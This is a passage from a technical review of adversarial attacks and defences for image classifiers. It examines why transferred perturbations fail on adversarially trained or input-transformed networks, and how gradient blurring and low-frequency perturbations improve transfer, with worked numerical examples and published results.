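| Perturbed, with a fixed new label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from robust features, because the perturbation may also shift those slightly towards the new class. The fixed labels rule this out, because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs cats and lose accuracy on the test. A score of 43.7% therefore means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

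A second experiment instead kept the features that an adversarially trained network used and made the others uninformative. For each photograph, the researchers adjusted the pixels of an unrelated one until the network's late activations matched those for the first photograph. Standard training on these adjusted pictures produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network's activations, the newly trained network had almost no robustness.

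Ilyas and colleagues also linked these features to transfer. They trained five architectures on pictures perturbed against one ResNet-50 and given fixed wrong labels. When the same architectures were given standard training instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from these pictures. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. All the targets in the five-architecture comparison were standard networks, so applying the result to defended targets requires inferring that adversarial training makes a network stop using the features these perturbations change.

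### How such a perturbation misses a defended target

Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical model shows the inference in its simplest form. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier therefore relies on the weak features.

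An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. The average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and the classifier is right 0.1% of the time. Another standard classifier, trained on a separate sample, relies on the same weak features and fails in the same way. A robust classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn $+1$ into $-1$.

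In this model, transfer fails because the defended classifier is robust on every example it classifies correctly. Real defended networks are less robust, since white-box attacks fool them far more often than transfer attacks do. For features to explain that difference, the defended network must have weaknesses of its own that perturbations computed on a standard surrogate don't exploit.

This can happen when two patterns share the same pixels. Take a row of eight pixels with an outline $O = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-)$, bright on one side and dark on the other, and a texture $T = (+,-,+,-,+,-,+,-)$. A surrogate with the gradient $3T + O$ uses both but gives more weight to texture. Its gradient is $(4,-2,4,-2,2,-4,2,-4)$, which has the same signs as $T$. A sign attack uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel, and the texture's larger weight determines that sign, so the perturbation contains none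 of the outline.

| Target | Gradient | Loss increase from the transferred step | White-box maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2T + O$ | 16 | 16 |
| Defended, with a little texture | $0.1T + O$ | 0.8 | 8 |
| Defended, outline only | $O$ | 0 | 8 |

The figures are per unit of budget. The step achieves all of the possible increase in loss against the standard target but at most a tenth of what is possible against the defended ones, although all the networks use the same eight pixels. An attention map with one cell for the whole row would show no difference between them. The defended targets aren't especially robust, since an attacker with access to those targets' gradients could raise their loss by half as much as on the standard target.

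In the example, the features a network uses also affect the size of its gradient. When the network stops using the texture, the gradient loses the texture's contribution. This halves the white-box maximum and changes the gradient's direction to one that the surrogate's step does not follow. An explanation based on features is therefore compatible with one based on gradient size or direction, because it offers a reason for both.

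### Why adversarial training makes gradients readable

Kim and colleagues proposed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks resemble objects because they point along the image manifold, the tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations that natural images occupy. Following a gradient along the manifold makes a picture look more like another natural image, while following one that points away from it adds what looks like noise.

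To test this, they trained a generative network to compress images into a short code and rebuild them, and used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version as its distance from the manifold. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those computed on standard networks. Larger training budgets brought them closer still. The measure may be somewhat biased toward this result, because a generator that compresses a CIFAR-10 picture into 128 numbers probably rebuilds smooth changes better than fine ones.

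Their explanation for the pattern, which they call a conjecture, is that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues' mathematical model, with two classes that each follow a normal distribution, allows a calculation. Let the class means be $\pm\mu$ with $\mu = (1, 0.1)$, and let the two features have variances 1 and 0.001. The first feature alone is right 84% of the time and the second 99.9%, but reversing the second takes a change of only about 0.2. The best standard classifier has the gradient

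$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \left(\frac{1}{1},\ \frac{0.1}{0.001}\right) = (1, 100)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances. This gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, although the classes differ mostly along the first. Its cosine with $\mu$ is 0.11.

In the model, adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length acts roughly like extra variance in every direction. If it adds 1 to each variance, the gradient becomes $(0.5, 0.1)$, whose cosine with $\mu$ is above 0.99. Following it now moves an example towards the other class, which is why the gradient looks meaningful. The two classifiers' gradients have a cosine of only 0.21, so a length-limited step computed on the standard classifier achieves about a fifth of the white-box maximum on the robust one. (A sign attack would still transfer perfectly here, because both gradients are positive in both entries. It fails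 only when patterns compete for the same pixels, as outline and texture do in the row of eight.)

### Smoother gradients or different evidence?

One network can have a cleaner gradient map than another even if both rely on the same features. Suppose two networks compute the same score, except that one adds a ripple $c\sin(kx)$ in some pixel value $x$. With $c = 0.01$ and $k = 1000$, the ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it changes the gradient by up to 10. This would make the gradient map noisier, but the two networks would still base nearly every decision on the same features. Adversarial training suppresses such ripples, so it could clean up the map without changing which features the network relies on.

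Some evidence supports this reading. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness research, notes that networks made robust by other methods also have readable gradients, and that claims of human alignment rest mostly on visualisations. Tsipras and colleagues mention one such method, which penalises the gradient during training. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) adds that countless different gradients would look equally meaningful to a person, since there are many ways to make a picture look more like a given class. A readable gradient therefore can't identify which evidence a network uses.

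Zhang and Zhu's SmoothGrad maps still differed, even though averaging should remove most of the ripple. This partly answers the objection, but they compared the maps by eye, and the noise they added was strong enough that it may have disturbed a standard network's features more than a defended one's.

In a numerical test, Kim and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by gradient, replaced between 10% and 90% of them with a constant, and trained new networks on the damaged images. If the ranking is good, removing the top pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the bottom pixels should reduce it less. Unlike in the deletion and insertion tests, the original network's confidence doesn't affect the score, because the new networks are trained on the damaged images. Rankings generally improved as the training budget grew, except for the plain gradient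 of networks trained with a length limit when the bottom pixels were removed. The better maps therefore contain more information about where the evidence is. But a network with the same features and fewer ripples could also pass this test, so the result doesn't show whether the features changed.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of natural images. For three ways of making networks robust, the resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. This suggests that smoothness alone doesn't explain readable gradients, because the most robust networks should then have had the most readable ones. But on small ImageNet pictures the excessively robust networks also lost accuracy, so they may have learned less about the classes.

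The strongest replies come from experiments that don't depend on reading a gradient map. Ripples alone would not explain why standard networks do better than defended networks on shuffled pictures and worse on saturated pictures. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, a new network learned to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations that look like noise to a person. So at least some of the apparent noise in a standard network's gradient is information that the network uses and that other standard networks can learn to use.

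None of these experiments tested whether relying less on texture helps a network resist transferred perturbations. Zhang and Zhu mention related work in which Luo and colleagues removed random neurons before training to make a network depend less on local texture, and reported better resistance to black-box attacks. A cleaner test would run transfer attacks on networks like the Tiny ImageNet one that did well on stylised images but had no white-box robustness. If the attacks fooled such a network as often as they fool a standard one, a preference for shape would not be enough to protect a classifier.

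## What do input transformations do to a transferred perturbation?

An input transformation can erase part of a perturbation, misalign it with the classifier's filters, or add changes that counteract it. It can be applied without changing the classifier, which then still relies on a standard model's features. In such cases, the effects of adversarial training can't explain why transferred perturbations fail.

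In most of the original experiments, the attacker computed the perturbation on the target's own classifier, without the transformation. This is an unusual transfer attack because the attacker has the classifier's parameters. But because the surrogate and the classifier behind the transformation are the same network, the transformation must be the cause if the perturbation stops working.

### JPEG compression

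JPEG compression alters an image by rounding. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. The weights are called coefficients. JPEG divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $q$ from a table, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by $q$ again when it decompresses the file:

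$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

Suppose a coefficient is 83 and a perturbation raises it to 97. With a step of 40, both values round to 80 and the change disappears. With a step of 10, they round to 80 and 100, so the change grows from 14 to 20.

A large quantization step doesn't always remove a perturbation. With a step of 40, coefficients of 99 and 101 round to 80 and 120, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 40. If coefficients were spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 14 would vanish 65% of the time and become 40 the other 35%, so the average change would still be 14. JPEG removes fine perturbations more reliably because most fine-detail coefficients in photographs are close to zero, and a coefficient that goes from 2 to 16 still rounds to 0.

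JPEG keeps files small by rounding fine detail in larger steps than coarse patterns, because people notice errors in fine detail less. At a quality setting of 75 out of 100, the steps in the usual table for brightness range from about 5 for some coarse patterns to about 60 for some fine ones. Perturbations computed on standard networks tend to contain a lot of fine, noise-like detail, which JPEG stores least precisely.

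An attack with a perturbation budget of 4 can change a brightness coefficient by at most 32, while a budget of 16 allows a change of up to 128, which is more than any step in that table.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG at quality 75 and four other transformations. They found that JPEG was a weak defence when the attacker had the gradients of a network retrained on compressed images. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) adjusts JPEG's table of quantization steps to remove as much of the perturbation as possible while preserving the image's original features, and retrains the classifier on compressed images.

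### Rebuilding the image from parts

Total variance minimisation, another of the five transformations, keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the simplest image that roughly agrees with them:

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming image, $z$ is the rebuilt one, and $M$ is 1 at the pixels to keep and 0 elsewhere. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ measures how much neighbouring pixels in $z$ differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that term.

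A row of four pixels that all have the value 100 has a total variation of 0. Adding the perturbation $(+4, -4, +4, -4)$ raises the total variation to 24, which total variation minimization can lower by smoothing the perturbation away. Adding $(+4, +4, +4, +4)$ leaves the total variation at 0, so removing that perturbation would not lower it.

Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a collection of a million patches of clean photographs. The attacker has not altered any of these patches, so the perturbation can only affect which ones the method picks.

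An unchanged ResNet-50 classified 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly with either method. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops did better, at 40% to 60%. Without a transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 76%. Guo and colleagues note that the network had seen random crops in training but none of the other transformations, so some of the errors probably came from the transformations themselves.

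"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" also reports results for networks retrained on transformed images. With quilting, the retrained ResNet-50 classified 65.6% of images correctly under an iterative attack computed on the original network. When the attacker computed the perturbations on the retrained network, still without the quilting step, accuracy fell to 33.2%. About half of the accuracy in the first test therefore depended on the attacker using the original network's gradients. The paper's best-known claim, that its best defence stops 90% of strong black-box attacks, is based on retrained networks, so it combines the effect of the transformation with that of a new network.

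### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then padded it with zeros to 331. Most of the perturbation remains, but resizing blends neighbouring pixel values, and the pattern reaches the network's filters at a different scale and position.

The experiments used 5,000 photographs that all the networks in the study classified correctly. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy, in percent, when the attacker computed the perturbation on the same network without the added step. For comparison, the middle column gives the accuracy when the experimenters changed only the image's brightness, by a random amount.

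| Attack | No transformation | Random brightness | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 2 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 65.1 |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 79.4 | 98.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0 | 34.5 | 96.9 |

The last two attacks minimize the perturbation needed to cross the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the image back across it. Changing the brightness leaves the perturbation's pattern intact, yet it undid most of the DeepFool attacks, so the figures of 97% and 98% partly reflect how fragile these attacks are. The fast gradient sign method uses its whole perturbation budget, and random brightness changes hardly weakened it. Resizing and padding did weaken it, so they must also damage the perturbation itself.

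Resizing an image very slightly can weaken a perturbation. Enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 36.4% to 51.0% under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 10. Padding by one pixel without resizing raised accuracy under the second attack only from 34.5% to 38.8%. This suggests that blending neighbouring pixels matters more than shifting them, although the attacker in the padding test had already allowed for three of the four possible positions.

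An attacker can also build a perturbation that still works after the transformation. When Xie and colleagues computed Carlini and Wagner's attack over 21 combinations of size and position, the defended Inception v3's accuracy fell to 62.9%. The diverse-inputs and translation-invariant attacks apply much the same idea to a surrogate model.

### Learned denoisers

A denoiser can remove most of a perturbation from the pixels without restoring the label. Liao and colleagues tested this with attacks computed on Inception v3, alone or together with two other networks, at a perturbation budget of 16. Their first denoiser, trained on pixels, reduced the average pixel error by more than 60%, but Inception v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A denoiser trained on the classifier's logits raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its output had a larger pixel error than the attacked image.

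A three-pixel example shows how this is possible. Suppose the classifier's loss gradient is $(10, 1, 1)$, the perturbation is $(1, 1, 1)$, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 3.

| | Remaining difference from the clean image | Total pixel error | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | +12 |
| After the pixel-trained denoiser | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | +4.8 |
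| After the logit-trained denoiser | (−0.5, 2, 2) | 4.5 | −1 |

The first denoiser removes 60% of the error, but the attack still works. The second keeps the correct label, even though it overcorrects the most important pixel and increases the error in the other two. Liao and colleagues found both effects in their denoiser, which subtracted more than the whole perturbation on average and also added changes that favoured the correct label.

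Another test measured ordinary transfer, using perturbations computed on Inception v4. At a perturbation budget of 16, the denoiser raised Inception v3's accuracy from 41.0% to 72.2%, compared with 62.0% for an ensemble adversarially trained Inception v3. The same denoiser raised a ResNet's accuracy from 48.6% to 72.7%, almost as much as a denoiser trained for that ResNet, so its corrections transfer between networks much as perturbations do. The denoiser's training did not use Inception v4, but it did use the same kinds of sign attack as the test.

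### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, deliberately bury the perturbation in noise and then remove the noise. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures one small step at a time. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked image with random noise $z$:

$$x_{\mathrm{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\, z$$

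A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. The diffusion model then runs its usual denoising steps from that point, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Assuming a noise schedule common for diffusion models, the noise added in the ImageNet experiments has a standard deviation of about 66 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the perturbation changes each value by at most 4. The diffusion model has to regenerate the fine detail from what it learned about photographs, so it is unlikely to reproduce the perturbation.

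However, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel averages out over larger areas. Its average over a block of 32 by 32 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 2, so a uniform shift of 4 across the block would still be detectable. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but too much noise also destroys the subject of the picture, so the amount has to be a compromise.

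In their transfer test, AutoAttack with a budget of 4 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without purification to 0%. With purification, accuracy was 67.0% on the same attacked images and 67.8% on clean ones. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Purification probably lowered it more, since a standard ResNet-50 usually scores about 76% on clean images. When the attack took the purifier into account, accuracy was 40.9%. Purifying and classifying one image took about 17 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.06 seconds for classification alone.

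Recent transfer attacks do better against purification. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) computed eight attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate and ran the resulting images through DiffPure. The seven earlier attacks succeeded on 15.9% to 35.5% of images, compared with averages of 51% to 83% across nine undefended networks, including the surrogate. Purification itself causes some errors, so the attacks probably didn't cause all of these successes.

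Shaar and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 63.9%. It uses part of the image generator Stable Diffusion to encode a picture in compressed form, changes that code instead of changing the pixels directly, then decodes the result. The decoder mostly produces smooth changes that follow the image's structure. They argue that such changes are harder for purifiers to separate from the picture, which fits the calculation for the 32 by 32 block.

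The comparison isn't like for like, though, because the attack only penalises changes above its nominal budget of 16 and doesn't forbid them. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 20 per pixel value, which a strict limit of 16 would rule out, so some of the advantage may come from a larger perturbation. Eight participants judged these images to be unmodified 19.0% of the time, about as often as images from one of the pixel-based attacks and far less often than clean images (91.5%).

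### The same classifier with a different gradient

A transformation changes the gradient that an attacker would need, even if the classifier stays the same. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole defended classifier is

$$\nabla_x J(f(t(x)), y) = D_t(x)^\top \, \nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = t(x)}$$

where $t$ is the transformation, $f$ is the classifier, and the matrix $D_t(x)$ contains the derivative of each transformed pixel with respect to each original one. The classifier's own gradient now comes from the transformed image $u$ instead of from $x$, and the matrix then mixes its entries.

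Suppose a transformation replaces two pixels by their average, and the classifier's gradient is $(5, -3)$ both before and after the averaging. The attacker's sign step is $(+, -)$, which raises the bare classifier's loss by 8 per unit of budget. The defended classifier's gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

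The transferred step now has no effect, while the best step, $(+, +)$, raises the loss by 2. The transformation has made the gradient smaller and changed its direction, as adversarial training can, but without changing any of the classifier's features.

When a transformation shifts the image, backpropagating through it shifts the gradient back. Dong and colleagues use this to derive the translation-invariant attack. JPEG compression includes a rounding step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is a form of gradient masking.

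### What a different attention map means here

A gradient map drawn on the original pixels can change for the same reason. In the two-pixel example, the map changes from $(5, -3)$ to $(1, 1)$ and looks smoother, like that of an adversarially trained network, although no training has taken place.

An input transformation changes the image but not the network's weights. If the class activation map changes, it is because the transformed image contains different evidence, or the same evidence in a different place, rather than because the network has learned to rely on other regions. For example, if compression blurs a dog's fur but leaves its face sharp, the map may move towards the face, as it would on a standard network given the same blurred photograph.

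Some of the difference may be purely geometric. Random padding can move the picture by up to 32 pixels, about one cell of Inception v3's final grid. If a map marks a block of 3 by 3 cells and the block moves one cell to the right, the old and new blocks share 6 of the 12 cells they cover together, so their intersection over union is 0.5 even though the network uses the same part of the object. Anyone comparing such maps should first undo the resizing and padding.

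This complicates the region explanation of Dong and colleagues, because a transformation that changes the map usually damages the perturbation too, and that damage alone could make the attack fail. For defences such as compression or purification, an experimenter could separate the two effects by transforming the clean image first and then adding the perturbation. If this perturbation fooled the classifier, the original attack would have failed because the perturbation was damaged. If it still failed, the change in the image's evidence could be the cause.

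### Transformations combined with adversarial training

The top two entries in the NeurIPS 2017 defence competition combined a transformation with adversarially trained networks. The winning entry, by Liao and colleagues, put a separate denoiser in front of each of four networks and averaged the networks' logits. Two of the four networks had been trained with ensemble adversarial training.

The second-placed entry, by Xie and colleagues, scored 0.924 with random resizing and padding, while the same kind of ensemble adversarially trained network scored 0.773 without them. Resizing and padding probably account for most of the difference, but the entry also averaged predictions over 30 random versions of each image, some of them flipped.

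Their own experiments separate the two defences better. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two versions of Inception ResNet v2. The attacker computed each perturbation on the same version of the model, without the input transformation.

| Network | Fast gradient sign, budget 10 | The same, with resizing and padding | Carlini and Wagner | The same, with resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
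| Standard | 61.2 | 71.3 | 0.3 | 97.7 |
| Ensemble adversarially trained | 90.2 | 94.3 | 0.9 | 98.8 |

Adversarial training provided most of the protection against the single-step attack, and the transformation provided nearly all of it against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The 90.2% figure also calls for some caution. Without the transformation, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 84.4% at a budget of 2 to 90.2% at a budget of 10. This rise is a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller perturbation, so a good attack would never do worse as the budget grew.

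Attention maps of the combined entries reflect both adversarial training and the input transformation. If the maps in the 2019 figure came from the competition versions of the denoiser and random resizing, adversarial training could explain some of the difference that Dong and colleagues attribute to transforming the input. Redrawing each map without the transformation would show how much of the difference remains.

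## Is the cause a difference of region or of spatial frequency?

For older defences, the evidence favours spatial frequency, meaning how rapidly a pattern varies across the image. Neither explanation accounts for much of why current defences resist transferred examples.

Dong and colleagues built the translation-invariant attack on the region hypothesis, which holds that a perturbation fails on defended classifiers because it is too closely tied to the surrogate's discriminative region. They expected a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image to be less tied to that region and transfer better, and it does transfer better. But the attack works by blurring the surrogate's gradient, which also removes fine detail from the perturbation. Removing that detail could produce the same improvement without any difference in region.

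### From shifted images to a blurred gradient

The attack looks for one perturbation that raises the loss on a whole set of shifted images:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big), \qquad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, each between $-k$ and $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on that shift. With $k = 7$ there are 225 shifted images, so computing the gradient for every one would make each step take 225 times as much computation.

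By the chain rule, the gradient of one term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same amount:

$$\nabla_x J\big(T_{ij}(x), y\big) = T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_u J(u, y)\Big|_{u = T_{ij}(x)}\Big)$$

Dong and colleagues then assume that the gradient at the shifted image is nearly the same, pixel for pixel, as the gradient $g$ at the original image. The attacker therefore needs only $g$, and the sum becomes

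$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}(g) = W * g$$

where $*$ stands for convolution and the kernel $W$ is a small grid containing the weights. In other words, the attack blurs the gradient. The single-step version is $x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * g)$, and iterative attacks blur the gradient at every step.

Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which recognise an object wherever it appears. But if a network were exactly invariant, its gradient would move with the image, and averaging over shifts would not blur it. Take a row of five pixels with the gradient $(0, 0, 6, 0, 0)$, and give shifts of $-1$, 0 and 1 the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Moving each shifted gradient back restores $(0, 0, 6, 0, 0)$, so the average is the original gradient. The blurred result, $(0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, 0)$, appears only if the gradient stays in place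 when the image moves.

To support their assumption, they shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks varied smoothly. If anything, a loss that hardly changes when the image moves suggests the first case, in which averaging would change nothing. Real networks are not exactly invariant, so averaging over real shifts probably smooths the gradient somewhat, but the derivation doesn't show that this smoothing is as strong as the kernel's.

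Liang and colleagues tested an attack that actually shifts the image. One version averages the gradient over 20 copies, each shifted by up to about 90 pixels. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded on an average of 73.6% of images across eight undefended networks, including the surrogate. The blurred gradient averaged 55.3%, and the momentum attack without blurring averaged 49.5%. Shifting images can therefore help far more than the blur meant to approximate it, but this is not a direct test of the approximation, because the shifts were much larger than 7 pixels and the attack computed 20 times as many gradients.

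### Success rates against eight defences

Dong and colleagues used only standard models as surrogates to attack 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, with a perturbation budget of 16. The targets were three ensemble adversarially trained networks, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation, and the third-placed competition entry.

The table gives success rates in percent, without and with the blur. The middle column is for the single-step attack computed on Inception v3, and the last is for the diverse-inputs attack computed on four surrogates together.

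| Target | Single step, one surrogate | Diverse inputs, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, trained with three networks | 15.6 → 28.2 | 66.0 → 84.8 |
| Inception v3, trained with four networks | 14.7 → 28.9 | 63.3 → 82.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 7.0 → 22.3 | 45.9 → 78.0 |
| Denoiser | 2.1 → 18.4 | 57.7 → 82.6 |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.5 → 19.8 | 51.7 → 81.4 |
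| JPEG compression | 19.9 → 25.5 | 82.5 → 83.4 |
| Total variance minimisation | 18.8 → 30.7 | 64.1 → 79.8 |
| Third-placed entry | 9.8 → 24.5 | 63.7 → 83.1 |
| Average | 11.8 → 24.8 | 61.9 → 82.0 |

The paper's best-known result is an average success rate of 82%. The same attack without the blur reaches 62%, because of the four surrogates and the random resizing, so the blur adds 20 points. The relative gain is largest for the single-step attack on the denoiser, where the blur raises the success rate almost ninefold.

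These figures are for a Gaussian kernel of 15 by 15 pixels, which gives smaller weights to larger shifts. Success rates rose with kernel size up to about 15 and then levelled off. A uniform kernel, which weights all shifts equally, did worse. With diverse inputs and Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded against the first target in the table on 32.6% of images with the uniform kernel and 46.9% with the Gaussian kernel.

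Against standard targets, Dong and colleagues used a smaller kernel of 7 by 7 pixels, reasoning that standard models have similar discriminative regions. For the single-step attack crafted on Inception v3, the success rate rose only from 35.9% to 37.3% on Inception v4, but from 49.7% to 62.0% on VGG-16. These gains are not directly comparable with those on defended targets, which were measured with a larger kernel.

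The single-step gains nearly disappear when the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length. On the first target in the table, blurring raises the success rate only from 13.7% to 15.2%, and with all four surrogates the rate falls from 26.6% to 26.1%. Iterative attacks still benefit substantially. With four surrogates, blurring raises the average success rate of the diverse-inputs attack from 50% to 62%. The length limit allowed a typical change of 10 per pixel value instead of 16, which may account for part of the difference.

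### The blur as a low-pass filter

A low-pass filter keeps patterns that vary slowly across an image and weakens those that vary quickly. Convolving the image with a Gaussian kernel is a standard way to do this. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that an earlier team that included Sharma won a 2018 attack competition by applying a Gaussian filter to the gradient.

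The amount the filter removes depends on the width of the Gaussian, which Dong and colleagues describe in two inconsistent ways. They set the standard deviation to $\sigma = k/\sqrt{3}$ but say the kernel's radius is then $3\sigma$, which would require $\sigma = k/3$. For $k = 7$, these formulas give 4.0 and 2.3 pixels. The table shows the share of a striped pattern's strength that remains after blurring with each 15 by 15 kernel.

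| Distance from one bright stripe to the next | $\sigma = 2.3$ | $\sigma = 4.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.1% | 2% |
| 8 pixels | 19% | 3% |
| 16 pixels | 66% | 36% |
| 64 pixels | 97% | 94% |

With either width, the finest stripes almost vanish and the coarsest are nearly unchanged. The disagreement matters only for patterns in between.

The sign step makes the effect larger because the stronger pattern determines nearly all the signs. If the fine pattern is stronger before the blur and the coarse pattern is stronger after it, the attack shifts its full budget from fine to coarse.

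The row of eight pixels with an outline $O$ and a texture $T$ shows why this could help against defended targets in particular. The surrogate's gradient was $3T + O$, so its sign step followed the texture. A blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ cancels the alternating texture except at the ends of the row, and the sign step then follows the outline.

| Target | Gradient | Loss increase without blur | Loss increase with blur |
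|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2T + O$ | 16 | 8 |
| Defended, with a little texture | $0.1T + O$ | 0.8 | 8 |
| Defended, outline only | $O$ | 0 | 8 |

Per unit of budget, the blur makes the attack ten times as damaging to one defended target. The attack affects the other defended target only with the blur, which also halves the damage to the standard target. All these networks use the same eight pixels, so a difference of region does not explain the improvement on the defended targets.

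### Frequency masks of equal size

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether smooth perturbations work because they are smooth or because an attack searches more easily when it has fewer possible perturbations to consider. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes the whole perturbation as a weighted sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does for each small block of an image.

A mask sets the weights of some frequency components to zero before the perturbation is rebuilt from the rest. At one setting, each mask kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 components, or about 18%. One mask kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. If the improvement came from searching over fewer components, all four masks should help. The researchers also tried masks that kept more or fewer components.

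The experiments used the momentum attack on 1,000 images from the competition's development kit. The untargeted attacks took one or ten steps with a budget of 16, and the targeted attacks took ten steps with a budget of 32. The standard target was NASNet-Large, and the defended target was an ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Four more targets placed the input transformations from the top four competition entries in front of that defended network.

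The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three in every setting. In transfer attacks on the defended targets, it also clearly outperformed the unrestricted attack when any wrong label counted as success. Targeted attacks did not transfer to these targets with or without the mask. Replacing the mask with a Gaussian blur, or with shrinking the perturbation and enlarging it again, produced the same pattern. This connects the experiment with the translation-invariant attack, which derives its blur from shifted images, because a blur gives much the same benefit without that derivation.

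The competition entries' transformations gave the networks behind them almost no extra protection against smooth, low-frequency perturbations. In one test, the attacker computed the perturbations on the defended network without its transformation. The low-frequency perturbations fooled the network as often with Liao and colleagues' denoiser as without it. The denoiser had been trained on the fine-grained perturbations of sign attacks, so it may never have learned to recognise smooth ones.

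The white-box attacks test the region hypothesis most directly, because the surrogate and the target are the same network and so cannot rely on different regions. When Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with its own gradients, the low-frequency mask still raised the success rate of the single-step attack. The mask also helped the targeted attack, but not the ten-step untargeted attack, which nearly always succeeded without it.

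On the standard network, the mask weakened white-box attacks and did not improve transfer from other standard models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences are roughly as vulnerable to smooth perturbations as undefended models. Defended and undefended targets were most similar in vulnerability when the surrogates were adversarially trained too. With standard surrogates, the difference between defended and undefended targets shrank but did not disappear.

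The claim that smoothness helps only against defended targets has weaker support, because it rests on results from a single undefended target. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, blurring the gradient raised the momentum attack's success on an undefended vision transformer from 21.1% to 31.6%, and Dong and colleagues found the 12-point gain on VGG-16. Undefended networks seem to differ in how much they depend on fine detail.

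Low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that people can notice them at a budget of 16 when the mask keeps a grid of 128 by 128 or smaller, although the subject of the picture remains obvious. The budget does not account for how the changes are arranged, so a comparison at equal visibility would probably show a smaller advantage for low-frequency perturbations.

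### Small images or a stronger defence?

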